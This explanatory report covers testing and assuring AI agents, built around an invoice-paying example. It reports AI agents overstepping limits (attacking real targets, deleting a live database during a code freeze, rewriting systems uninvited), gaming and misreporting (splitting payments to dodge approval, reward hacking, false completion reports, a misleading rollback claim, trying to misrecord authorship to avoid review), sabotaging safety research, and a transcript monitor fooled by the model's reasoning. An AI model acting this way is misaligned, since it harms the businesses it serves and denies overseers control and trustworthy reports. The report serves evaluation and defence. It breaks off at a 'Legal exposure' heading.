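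AISI ran a similar replay of its own incident and published the results in October. Järviniemi and colleagues cut the record off just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They corrected the misleading words in its summary, then added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. A simulator supplied the results of the model's later actions, so nothing reached the real internet.

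Adding statements that the target was real did not lower the attack rate. Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays with 16 such additions. With only about four, it said more than half the time, when researchers stopped it and asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. It still carried on with the attack when left to work. After the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 replays. With so few replays, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

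One plain sentence stopped Mythos 5's original plan in Anthropic's experiment, while 16 additions failed in AISI's. One possible reason is where the information appeared. Anthropic put its statement in the latest tool result, immediately before the model's next action, whereas AISI put its additions in a long summary of earlier work. This explanation would fit the way scope reminders became less effective after a few turns, but nobody has tested it directly.

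Other models showed the same gap between words and actions. Of the seven models in AISI's main comparison, all except Opus 5.5 often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. However, when researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 but slight or absent for the others. The manufacturer should therefore test what the agent does with a suspicious invoice, because what it says about such invoices may be a poor guide.

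### Reading test results after the incidents

The incidents make bad test results harder to dismiss, because Mythos 5 attacked real people while its output justified the attacks by stating that they weren't real. This weakens the argument that a model attacks simulated people only because it has identified them as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating misconduct in a test as important evidence even if the model's output states that it is in a simulation.

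Good test results have become harder to rely on. Anthropic's checks before release did not show that Mythos 5 would behave this badly. The company had never tested a security exercise that mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation and could not be solved within the rules. Anthropic has since added such exercises, and the newer models do better on them, though they also recognise tests more often. The company expects that other gaps in its testing remain.

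A single good outcome can also mislead. In July, Anthropic took some comfort from the internal research model having stopped once it realised its target was real. When Anthropic later replayed that moment, the model stopped in only about 5.5% of replays. The July account might have been much less hopeful if the model had not stopped the first time.

There are also good reasons not to apply these rates to ordinary business agents. The models were told to break into something, and the testers had switched off safeguards that normally block such work. Anthropic thinks similar behaviour is unlikely when nobody has asked Claude to carry out an attack. An invoice agent has no such instruction, so a 60% attack rate in a hacking exercise doesn't estimate how often it would steal. But it will still meet tasks it can't complete within the rules, such as paying an invoice that is due today and has no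 matching order, and agents can overreach in such ordinary work too.

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) argues that the findings are relevant outside evaluations because people increasingly leave models to do long tasks unsupervised. That is a fair reason to investigate whether business agents have the same weakness, but it doesn't show how common the weakness is among them.

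### Testing the system that runs

The most direct way to address the first gap is to test the deployed configuration, with its real safeguards, permissions and memory. Anthropic checked three of the incidents against its products' safeguards and found that its cybersecurity classifiers would have blocked all three early on, probably because the instructions described an offensive exercise. The result is therefore weak evidence that the classifiers would block harmful actions by an agent whose instructions are about invoices.

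The results for auto mode, which automatically checks each action in Claude Code, were more relevant but varied more between models. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's. After a block, Mythos 5 often tried a similar action and was blocked again.

Another of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's written reasoning had led it to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and gave the monitor only the messages, tool calls and results, it flagged about 50%. The failure again came from the interaction between parts, in this case the agent and the monitor. The manufacturer could build its own monitor the same way and have it assess a payment from the invoice, the order and the call to the payment tool.

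Realistic test environments address the second gap but can be dangerous. AISI's agents could harm outsiders because the internet connection was real. AISI is now building finer controls on network access, and monitoring that can block an action during a test. Fully simulated environments are safer, but current models often detect the simulation. A language model writes the messages from simulated people, and Anthropic notes that they can read that way.

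A manufacturer can make a convincing test more easily than a developer can, because it already has years of real invoices and a finance system it can copy, and it doesn't need to simulate the whole internet. In shadow mode, the agent would read the same live mail it will handle later, and only the simulated payment confirmation would distinguish the test from production.

Replaying production traffic goes further. In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI forecasts misaligned behaviour by simulating deployment with internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent. The manufacturer could likewise replay its own traffic whenever it plans to change its model or prompt.

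1. It saves a month of the invoice agent's sessions, including every tool result.
2. It cuts each session just before the agent changed something, such as releasing a payment.
3. The new version of the agent continues from that point, without access to the real finance system.
4. A program compares its next action with what the old agent did, and staff examine the differences.

At 24,000 small invoices a year, one month provides about 2,000 sessions to replay. If the new version makes no wrong payments in any of them, its true error rate could still be as high as about one in 670. Three months without a wrong payment would support the manufacturer's target of one in 2,000. Only about eight attacks arrive in a month, so testers would have to add more to the saved emails.

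A replay also has no result to return if the new version looks up a record that the old one never opened. Somebody then has to copy the record from the finance system as it stood that day, or a simulator has to generate it. The further the new version departs from the old one, the more the replay becomes an ordinary simulation. Cutting each session just before a payment also leaves the old agent's decisions in the history, so the manufacturer should run some sessions from the beginning.

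Retesting after each change limits how long an enterprise relies on outdated results, but a short test can't cover everything an agent will encounter in a long deployment. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* discusses a 24-hour review that Anthropic introduced before using an earlier model more widely inside the company. The most concerning behaviour appeared only later, in monitored use. The institute wants less reliance on tests before release and more on staged release, live monitoring and repeated decisions about whether an agent may continue.

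### Measuring the gap

Developers could measure how much a model's behaviour differs between tests and production by recreating real incidents. When monitoring catches a model doing something harmful in real work, they could rebuild the situation as a test, run it several hundred times, and compare how often the model does the same thing in the test and in similar real sessions. If the rates matched across many kinds of work, buyers could put more trust in a test that found no harm. If the model behaved well in the rebuilt tests but badly in production, buyers would have to give less weight to its good scores.

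Comparing behaviour in tests and production requires rates as well as anecdotes. OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* in September 2026 with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. Such reports help testers write new scenarios, but a buyer also needs to know how many sessions the developer searched and how much its monitors miss. An outside group could check both. Anthropic has agreed to give METR wide-ranging access to its transcripts and staff for a review of its four incidents.

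To find out how much evaluation awareness matters, researchers would need to vary it while keeping the task the same. They could include obvious signs of a test in one group of runs, remove them from another, and confirm that evaluation awareness differed between the two. If harmful actions were equally rare in both groups, the newest Claude models' low rates would look like real improvement.

The manufacturer can run a smaller version of this itself by sending the same malicious invoices to its test copy and to the live agent, with the finance system set to hold any resulting payment or change. About 800 invoices to each would usually be enough to distinguish a 1% attack success rate from a 3% one, though it would need more if many of the invoices used the same trick. If the live agent did clearly worse, the manufacturer would have to look for the cause in the agent's connections and memory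 as well as in the model.

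## Failures that happen without an attacker

Malicious invoices test only a small part of the agent's work. In the earlier example, the manufacturer receives 100 attacks a year and 24,000 small, legitimate invoices. An agent could resist every attack and still lose the manufacturer money by mishandling legitimate invoices.

Red-team scores can leave out such losses because the scoring program usually checks only for the harmful action the attacker wanted. Suppose a PDF tells the agent to replace Norbury Packaging's account number, and the agent ignores the instruction but pays the invoice twice. The account number is still correct, so the program records a failed attack. If this happened in four of 100 runs and the other attacks also failed, the attack success rate would be 0% despite four duplicate payments.

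### Five ways to get an invoice wrong

| Failure | What the agent does | In accounts payable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain error | Understands the task but gets a fact or step wrong | Pays Norbury Plastics, another supplier on file, instead of Norbury Packaging |
| Misread instruction | Carries out a different task from the one the company meant | Told to hold Norbury's invoices during a dispute, holds only the disputed one and pays the rest |
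| Exceeding the task's scope | Changes something nobody asked it to change | While paying one invoice, deletes another supplier's account number because it looks out of date |
| Cheating to satisfy a check | Passes the check but defeats its purpose | Splits Norbury's £18,400 into four payments of £4,600, because payments above £5,000 need a clerk |
| False report of completion | Reports work or checks that it didn't do | Gets an error message for three payments but lists all 96 as paid in the daily summary |

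These failures need different remedies. A clearer instruction would probably have prevented the misreading, but it wouldn't stop the split payment, because in that case the agent applied the £5,000 limit exactly as written. The finance system's limit of £10,000 a day to any one account would stop the third of the four payments, whatever the agent's reason for making it.

Anthropic found most of these failures in everyday use by its own staff, with no attacker. Its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports a search of 886 such uses of a nearly final version. The model stated an unchecked guess as fact in 41 of them and wrongly reported work as done or verified in 16. It worked around a block in nine, ignored an explicit instruction or required step in four, and invented details in three. If no use was counted twice,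 that is about 8% of the sample. Another copy of Claude did the search, so the counts depend on a model's judgement. Much of the work was software engineering rather than bookkeeping.

According to the same system card, Mythos 5 resisted prompt injection better than Claude Opus 4.8 on an older Gray Swan benchmark, where the chance of a successful attack within 100 attempts fell from 9.6% to 4.8%. But Mythos 5 took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of users' goals somewhat more often. Some of these happened because it interpreted users' permissions too liberally during early internal use. In some cases, Anthropic's analysis of the model's internal activity indicated that it recognised an action as a transgression while taking it.

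Going beyond a task isn't always harmful, which makes it harder to train away. Willison (2026), in *Claude Fable is relentlessly proactive*, describes giving Fable 5 a screenshot and one line asking why a scrollbar had appeared. When he came back, it was opening browser windows on his computer. It had also edited the application's templates to simulate a key press and written a small web server to collect measurements. This produced useful clues, and an older model took over and fixed the bug. An accounts department would be much less happy if its agent rewrote part of the finance system to trace a small discrepancy.

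### Two production incidents

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from Replit. He publicly reported that the agent destroyed live data, and the incident became the best-known case of its kind.

1. Lemkin declared a code freeze, which meant the agent was to change nothing without his permission.
2. The agent ran a command on the live database anyway and wiped records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies.
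3. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent admitted the deletion but told him that a rollback couldn't restore the data.
4. Lemkin tried the rollback, and it worked.

The code freeze existed only as text in a conversation, and the agent could still alter the live database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. A red team looking for ways an outsider could damage the data might well have noticed that the agent had too much access, but it would probably have missed this failure because no hostile message triggered it.

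A 2026 incident in Anthropic's system card is better documented, although the agent didn't delete anything. An engineer released a change to a live system and asked Claude to monitor it. About six minutes later, Claude reported that the release looked healthy. It had searched for one type of error while 77,000 errors accumulated under other names. An hour later, it still saw no reason to reverse the change.

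After staff identified the problem, Claude estimated that it affected 37,000 to 54,000 requests, then revised the figure to about a million. Claude also blamed the release for an alert that had gone off three and a half minutes before the release began, repeating another agent's claim without comparing the times.

There seems to have been no alarm that counted every failed request and reversed the release when the count passed a set number. Such an alarm wouldn't have depended on which error the agent searched for. A red team would have had little reason to look for this failure, since the agent was only reading logs, which most threat models would treat as safe. The manufacturer has a similar weakness if it relies on the agent to report that the day's payments went through.

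In another of Anthropic's examples, code written by an agent needed approval from two people, one more than code written by a person. Claude had saved a note in its memory to record the human user as the author, and it tried to do this to avoid the second approval, but a permission check blocked it. An invoice agent could do much the same by recording a clerk as the person who prepared a payment.

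### Cheating when nobody asks for it

Developers train models partly by rewarding them for passing automatic checks, which can teach them to pass a check without doing the work. Researchers call this reward hacking. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public set of benchmarks launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents reward hack in ordinary tasks. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios and averaged the share of runs in which the agent cheated.

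Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that an agent counted as cheating if it tampered with the scoring, reached its goal in a way that undermined the goal, or crossed a boundary it should have respected. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

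| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Opus 5's prompt-injection results are among the best evidence for letting agents act alone, but the model cheated in about one run in seven. The newest Gemini models were among the most resistant to injections but cheated more than the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models. A manufacturer that chose its model by attack success rate alone could easily pick one that splits payments to avoid the clerk.

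The order near the top of the table is uncertain, because the margin for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, but the gap between the top and bottom is far too large to be chance. The scenarios presumably give the agent an opportunity to cheat, so 14.1% isn't the rate to expect on routine invoices. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, but it also sells private ones to developers.

How often a model cheats seems to depend a good deal on how hard the task is. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or altering the function that checks the result. Some models almost never cheated on the standard tasks but did so more often on harder versions, where an honest solution was more difficult to find. A test that uses only tidy invoices could therefore miss what an agent does when a payment is due at month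 end and the purchase order is missing.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* also found that simple changes to the environment cut cheating by 5.7 percentage points, a relative fall of 87.7%, without reducing the share of tasks completed. This implies a drop from about 6.5% to 0.8%. For the invoice agent, a comparable change would be to apply the £5,000 limit to the total for each invoice, which would make splitting it pointless.

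Asking an agent whether it followed the rules is a poor way to check. The UK's AISI looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, counting any action that went outside the task's scope or broke an explicit rule. All five models cheated, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, and when testers asked about it afterwards, the models said it was wrong less than half the time. AISI treats its measured cheating rates as minimums because the automatic monitor may have missed some cases.

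Cheating can also spread between agents that share their work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. When agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had any teammate's work to copy. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated too. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected".

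If several of the manufacturer's agents share a log of how they handled difficult invoices, a clerk who catches a split payment should delete its entry. If the clerk only marks the entry as wrong, the other agents may still copy the method.

### How often agents overstep at work

There is no good public figure for how often business agents exceed their instructions. The most quoted one comes from a survey of 202 enterprise technology and security leaders by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA). *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises the results. In the survey, 65% reported that agents had acted out of scope, and 29% reported a measurable impact on their organisation.

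EMA compiled the report for Cequence Security, which benefits if buyers worry about agents. The 65% is a share of companies rather than tasks, so a company with one odd action in a million counts the same as a company with one every day. It may also include companies where an attacker provoked the action. On the other hand, 47% of respondents had no reliable list of their agents, so some companies have probably missed incidents.

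The answers about control are more useful to the manufacturer. Only 32.2% of respondents could automatically detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes, while 54.5% needed hours and manual work. Although 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, only 32.7% limited agents to the access their tasks required.

*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public complaints from sites such as GitHub and Hacker News, which give some idea of the failures users notice. A language model sorted the reports into overlapping categories. Overeagerness appears in 43.4% of the reports, destructive actions in 17.2% and reward hacking in 6.0%. About 79% involved no damage or a minor, recoverable loss, while 3.4% involved severe harm. Nobody has verified the reports, and people are unlikely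 to report cheating they didn't notice, so the low figure for reward hacking is weak evidence that it is rare.

### Right once and right every time

A model can answer a question correctly in a test and get the same question wrong the next day. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that people find easy, checks whether a model is right on every repeated run and on close variants of each task. Models from several providers fail some of these tasks.

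Many benchmarks give credit if any of *k* tries succeeds, a measure called pass@*k*. *Humanity's First Exam* uses a stricter one, pass^*k*, which requires all *k* to succeed. If each try has an independent chance *p* of being right, pass^*k* is *p*^*k*. If *p* is 97% and *k* is 5, pass@*k* is almost 100% but pass^*k* is 86%. The stricter measure is the relevant one for payments, because the company can't try paying Norbury five times and keep the best attempt.

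Two agents with the same score on one try can differ greatly on repeated runs. Suppose one agent always fails on the same 3% of invoices, perhaps those with handwritten corrections, and another has a 3% chance of failing on any invoice in each run. The first would get 97% of invoices right in all ten of ten runs, while the second would do so for only 74%.

The first agent makes its mistakes on handwritten invoices, so once engineers discover this, they can send those invoices to a clerk. The second agent's mistakes follow no such pattern, but the manufacturer could run it twice on each invoice before paying and have a clerk check any invoice where the answers differ. Both runs would be wrong on only about one invoice in 1,100. Running the first agent twice would not help, because it would make the same mistake again.

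The risk of error also grows with the number of steps in a task. If each step has an independent 0.5% chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one error is about 3% over the six steps of the Norbury invoice and about 22% over 50 steps (1 − 0.995^50). Across 24,000 invoices of six steps each, about 710 would contain an error. The manufacturer's target of one wrong payment in 2,000 allows only 12, so its checks would have to catch more than 98% of those errors before payment.

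The timing of checks matters a great deal. Suppose a check after each of the 50 steps catches 90% of errors and the agent corrects them at once. The chance that a run still contains an error falls from 22% to about 2.5%. A single check at the end that catches 90% of faulty runs lowers the chance to almost the same level, 2.2%, but it sends back a fifth of all runs, some of which may already have released a payment.

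A later step catches an earlier error only if it compares the result with something the error hasn't affected. If the agent looks up the wrong order, the amount will usually differ from the invoice, and the agent or the finance system can stop the payment. But if Norbury bills £18,400 every month and the agent picks last month's order, the supplier, amount and account all match the invoice. Checking the amount again wouldn't reveal the mistake, so the finance system needs a rule that an order can be paid only once.

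### Widening the red team

Supporters of red-teaming can reply that it isn't limited to simulating attackers. NIST's definition covers any structured effort to find flaws, and a tester can write a confusing instruction as easily as a malicious one. *Human-on-the-Bridge* (Bousetouane, 2026) provides some evidence for this. In adversarial conversations about finance, healthcare and programming, agents claimed to have updated a record without calling the tool that would do it, and skipped compulsory compliance steps without saying so. Their final answers looked fine, but a program could find the missing calls in the log. Bousetouane is affiliated with the maker of the testing tool, but that matters less here than it would for a subjective score, because anyone with the log can repeat the check.

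Red-teamers are good at finding failures because they think of the dispute, the missing order or the ambiguous email that a developer didn't. They are much less useful for measuring how often the agent fails, because they deliberately choose cases likely to break it. To estimate how often the agent makes ordinary errors or misreads instructions, the manufacturer needs to test it on a random sample of real invoices. If the agent processed about 6,000 different invoices without a wrong payment, that would support the manufacturer's target of no more than one in 2,000. Running 600 invoices ten times each wouldn't support that target, but it would show which invoices give inconsistent results.

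To detect actions outside the task's scope, a program can compare the finance system's records before and after each run and fail the run if anything changed that the task didn't require. This would catch the deleted account number even if the agent never mentioned it. Comparing the daily summary with the bank's record of payments is a similarly easy way to check for false reports.

A test for cheating has to offer the agent a tempting shortcut. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in computer tasks so that a program can reliably detect when an agent uses one. The manufacturer could give its test agent an overdue invoice with no order, and write access to a field marked "approved by". The agent should pass the invoice to a clerk, and any entry in the field counts as a failure. A red team could design dozens of these traps, which may be its most valuable contribution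 here.

Companies need monitoring to catch the failures that tests miss. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 cases that combine overreach with deception, and in five of them the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. But no agent in the collection effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. This helps a company only if a person or program reviews its logs.

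Developers can also test for destructive actions directly, but the results depend heavily on how the test begins. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model failed 0.8% of the time in a test of destructive actions on production systems, compared with 25.0% for Claude Opus 4.5. In replays of coding sessions where testers had already supplied part of the agent's work, Mythos Preview acted destructively 18% to 25% of the time. The manufacturer should therefore test its agent on half-finished sessions, after a payment has failed or a record has gone missing, as well as on new invoices.

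## How an assurance claim should be stated and who can rely on it

Suppose the manufacturer's project team tests the invoice agent and tells the finance director, "Our agent was red-teamed and no attack succeeded." The director must decide whether the agent may pay invoices of up to £5,000 without a clerk. The team's statement would be true whether a contractor had sent ten emails in an afternoon or skilled attackers had worked for a month, so it hardly helps with that decision.

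### Rewriting the claim

In this invented example, a team has edited its agent's instructions most weeks since the spring, so a claim about "our agent" could refer to any of several systems. The claim has to name the release that the testers attacked and list its model version, instructions, tools, memory settings and safeguards. If the model's developer sometimes sends requests to an older model, the claim has to list that model too.

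The claim also has to state the agent's permissions. During the test, the agent could pay only accounts on file, and a clerk approved every change of bank details. If the company later lets the agent change bank details without approval, it can't use this test to justify that.

Saying only that an agent was "red-teamed" leaves out how skilled the testers were and what kind of attacker they imitated. Here they played outsiders who could send any email, including from a supplier's hijacked mailbox. The two testers had both broken commercial agents before, and they worked for five days on a test copy, changing their attacks when those failed. With those facts, a reader can judge whether a criminal would put in more effort for a few thousand pounds.

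The claim that no attack succeeded depends on what counts as success. The checking program looked for wrong, duplicate and early payments and found none. But in nine attempts the agent told the sender when the company would pay a different supplier. The program didn't count this because no money moved. The team knows about the flaw and hasn't fixed it.

If the testers' 1,500 attempts were independent, the upper limit on the success rate would be 0.2%. But they made five attempts at each of 300 scenarios, and in a run with the safeguards off, successes clustered about as strongly as in Anthropic's browser test. Correcting for this clustering raises the limit to 0.52%, so the team hasn't shown that it meets its 0.2% target. On the assurance case's other assumptions, a rate of 0.52% would bring total losses to £15,200 a year, compared with £16,000 saved in clerk time. The finance director might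 still give approval, but would know that the margin is only £800 a year.

The claim should also list what nobody tested, who chose and paid the testers, and what would make it no longer valid. In this case the project team hired the testers, and its manager has promised the board the savings. That doesn't make the result wrong, but the finance director may want internal audit to choose the next firm.

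The finished claim reads:

> From 16 to 20 November 2026, two testers from an outside security firm attacked release 4.2 of the accounts-payable agent, configured as listed in Annex A, with its safeguards on. The agent could pay invoices of up to £5,000 without approval, but only to accounts on file. The finance system capped payments to any one account at £10,000 a day, and a clerk approved all changes to bank details. The testers acted as outsiders who could send anything to the invoice inbox, including from a hijacked supplier mailbox, but could not log in to company systems and did not know the names of the agent's tools. Both had broken commercial agents before. They could revise an attack after seeing it fail, and a program generated further variations. They made five attempts at each of 300 scenarios, and none caused a wrong, duplicate or early payment. For attacks like these, the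 success rate per attempt could still be as high as 0.52% (95% confidence, allowing for similar attempts). In nine attempts, the agent told the sender when the company would pay another supplier, and this flaw has not been fixed. The test did not cover insiders, attacks spread over several emails, emails in languages other than English, or errors the agent makes without an attacker. The accounts-payable project chose the firm and paid it £8,000. This claim lapses on 28 February 2027, or sooner if anyone changes the configuration, the agent's permissions or the finance system's limits, or if a real attack succeeds.

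The finance director can rely on this claim for one decision about one agent. Another company that bought the same agent couldn't adopt the claim as it stands, because its finance system may not enforce the same limits.

### Reasonable and limited assurance

The finance director might ask an auditor to confirm the claim. The usual international standard for assurance on anything other than past financial information is *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). It has two levels of assurance.

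For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, then gives a positive opinion, such as "In our opinion, the company's statement about its payment limits is correct in all material respects." For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk and reports only that they found nothing to suggest the statement is materially wrong. The auditor must warn readers in the report that limited assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance.

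Neither level is a percentage. The 95% in the manufacturer's claim allows for luck in the sample of attacks, but not for attempts the testers may have failed to record.

Most red-team reports don't qualify as limited assurance, even though "no attack succeeded" sounds much like it. An assurance engagement needs an independent practitioner whose written conclusion is meant to increase other people's confidence. The IAASB excludes consulting work, where the adviser and client agree the scope and the results are generally for the client alone. A typical red-team contract fits that description.

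An assurance claim also needs criteria that readers can see and that are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. The project team's definition of success was incomplete because it left out leaked payment dates. It wouldn't have been neutral if the team had dropped scenarios that the agent kept failing. Reliability is harder to achieve because attack success rates vary between sessions, so Srivastava and colleagues suggest running the test several times and using the typical result as a benchmark.

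Some of the standard's requirements would improve red-team reports even without an auditor. For example, the client must confirm in writing that it has handed over all the relevant information it knows of. If the project team ran the test three times and reported only the clean run, someone would have to sign a false statement to hide the other two.

An auditor may give different levels of assurance on different parts of a claim. Reasonable assurance seems feasible for the finance system's limits, because they are ordinary code that an auditor can test directly. Limited assurance is probably the most anyone could offer on the attack success rate. The auditor would need red-teamers as outside experts, would have to check their competence and objectivity, and would remain responsible for the conclusion.

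### What certificates and insurance cover

Few companies will commission an audit like this for one invoice agent. They are more likely to look for a certificate or an insurance policy.

| What the company has | What it supports | What it leaves open for the invoice agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AIUC-1 certificate | One agent passed a set of adversarial tests, and an auditor reviewed its controls | Whether the company runs the same version with the same tools and limits |
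| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | The organisation has policies and processes for managing AI | What the agent does with a malicious PDF |
| Insurance policy | An insurer will pay for listed losses up to a set amount | How likely a loss is, and who pays for excluded ones |

AIUC-1 comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that launched with $15 million from investors including Anthropic cofounder Ben Mann (Fortune, 2025). Sigman (2026), who works for the audit firm Schellman, writes in *What is AIUC-1* that certification usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC looks for gaps in the client's controls, helps the client fix them and then attacks the agent with tests that cover prompt injection, data leakage and unsafe tool calls. An auditor then reviews the evidence. Schellman adds that the tests use thousands of scenarios based on real incidents and that AIUC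 repeats them every quarter.

AIUC-1 certification is much better than a single report from a firm the vendor hired, because the testing is repeated and a second organisation examines the evidence. However, Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that the standard doesn't define "AI agent". The vendor decides which agent, tools and data flows to certify, and also picks the auditor. A vendor could therefore sell an agent that makes payments after certifying only a version that drafts them.

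Zeltser is more concerned about AIUC's own position. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that a certificate makes available. Sigman says it also helps fix the agents it later tests. Zeltser compares this with the credit-rating agencies whose fees came from the companies they rated, and whose inflated ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis.

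AIUC's founders reply that AIUC would directly bear losses on certified agents. LawAI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes a similar argument for compulsory liability insurance, which would put insurers' own capital behind their judgements of risk. The argument is good if the organisation doing the testing also bears the losses. But according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*, AIUC has described its policies, which cover up to $50 million, as backed by other insurers. If those insurers pay most of the claims, AIUC has less reason to be strict, though the insurers have a reason to check its work.

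ISO/IEC 42001 has a more conventional structure, in which accredited bodies issue the certificates. It covers how an organisation manages AI in general, so a certified company could still run an agent that follows instructions hidden in a PDF. The standard might help with a different part of the manufacturer's claim, because a company with good records of changes to its AI systems is more likely to notice that the claim has lapsed.

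Insurance for AI agents is new. ElevenLabs, a voice-AI company, introduced a policy that it described as the first of its kind and that requires AIUC-1 certification, according to AiNews' *ElevenLabs Introduces AI Agent Insurance for Enterprise Voice AI Deployment*. The law firm Fenwick explains that insurers used to cover AI losses implicitly, under policies for data breaches or software errors, but increasingly exclude them. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard forms for the US industry, introduced a generative-AI exclusion for general liability policies.

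Some exclusions are very broad. *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026) quotes one that rules out claims "in any way involving any actual or alleged use of generative artificial intelligence". A policy with that wording probably wouldn't cover a claim over a payment the invoice agent made, even if a clerk was partly to blame.

Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* predicts disputes over whose policy pays when an agent causes harm. The business using the agent may blame the developer, who may reply that the business set it up wrongly. A dated list of the agent's configuration and permissions, like the manufacturer's Annex A, would be useful evidence in such a dispute.

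Insurance would cover the manufacturer's losses in a very bad year, but it wouldn't make an attack less likely. At a success rate of 0.52%, the manufacturer's expected loss to attackers is £10,400 a year, and an insurer that believed this would have to charge more than £10,400. A quote of £3,000 would be informative because the insurer would be risking its own money on there being fewer attacks, a lower success rate or smaller losses than the £10,400 estimate implies.

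### Checking a published claim against its evidence

The same questions apply to developers' public claims. The Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, argues in *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic's June 2026 system card disclosed three safety regressions "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". The regressions concern prompt injection, conversations about self-harm, and sabotage of safety research.

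The criticism is strongest on prompt injection. In the card's executive summary, Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as broadly comparable to Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview and mentions its record result on a Gray Swan benchmark, but omits the browser test. Each cell below gives the share of attempts that succeeded, then the number of the 129 scenarios with at least one successful attempt. All results are with extended thinking.

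| Model | No safeguards | Safeguards in use at launch | Updated safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7%; 71 | 6.5%; 25 | 0%; 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.9%; 19 | 2.0%; 8 | 0%; 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5%; 81 | 0.5%; 5 | 0.08%; 1 |

With the safeguards in use at launch, browser attacks succeeded 13 times as often against Mythos 5 as against Opus 4.8. Anthropic planned to deploy updated safeguards but hadn't yet done so. It still called Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, "our most robust generally-available model". That was a fair description for coding, where 0.45% of attempts succeeded against Mythos 5 without safeguards and 7.03% against Opus 4.8. But a company choosing a browser agent that week could have wrongly concluded that Fable 5 resisted browser attacks better than Opus 4.8.

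Anthropic mentions the self-harm regressions in the executive summary, so the charge that it hid bad news is weak here. It says it largely dealt with them by updating the instructions used on claude.ai, its own chat service. Companies that build their own products on the model don't get those instructions automatically, so the configuration matters here too.

Simula also reports that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research. The UK AI Security Institute did find rates of 14% for Mythos 5 and 2% for Mythos Preview, but it was measuring how often each model continued sabotage that the institute had already written into the start of the session. Mythos 5 never sabotaged the research when it started the work itself. Simula's summary omits this important qualification. The institute still called the increase noteworthy. Anthropic left the increase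 out of the executive summary but included it among the key findings of a later chapter, where it judged the behaviour neither fully novel nor actively dangerous.

Simula found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5, and it credited Anthropic with disclosing more than OpenAI or Google about how its models compare with competitors'. It also objected to a safeguard that made Fable 5 perform worse on some advanced tasks without users being told. Anthropic changed that safeguard two days after publishing the card. Requests for those tasks now go to an Opus model, and Anthropic's apps notify the user.

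Anthropic could have corrected its prompt-injection summary with two sentences: "In the browser, with current safeguards, attackers succeeded in 6.5% of attempts and in 25 of 129 scenarios. Updated safeguards, not yet deployed, stopped every attack." A stricter version would add an upper limit and the number of people who wrote the attacks.

### Legal exposure

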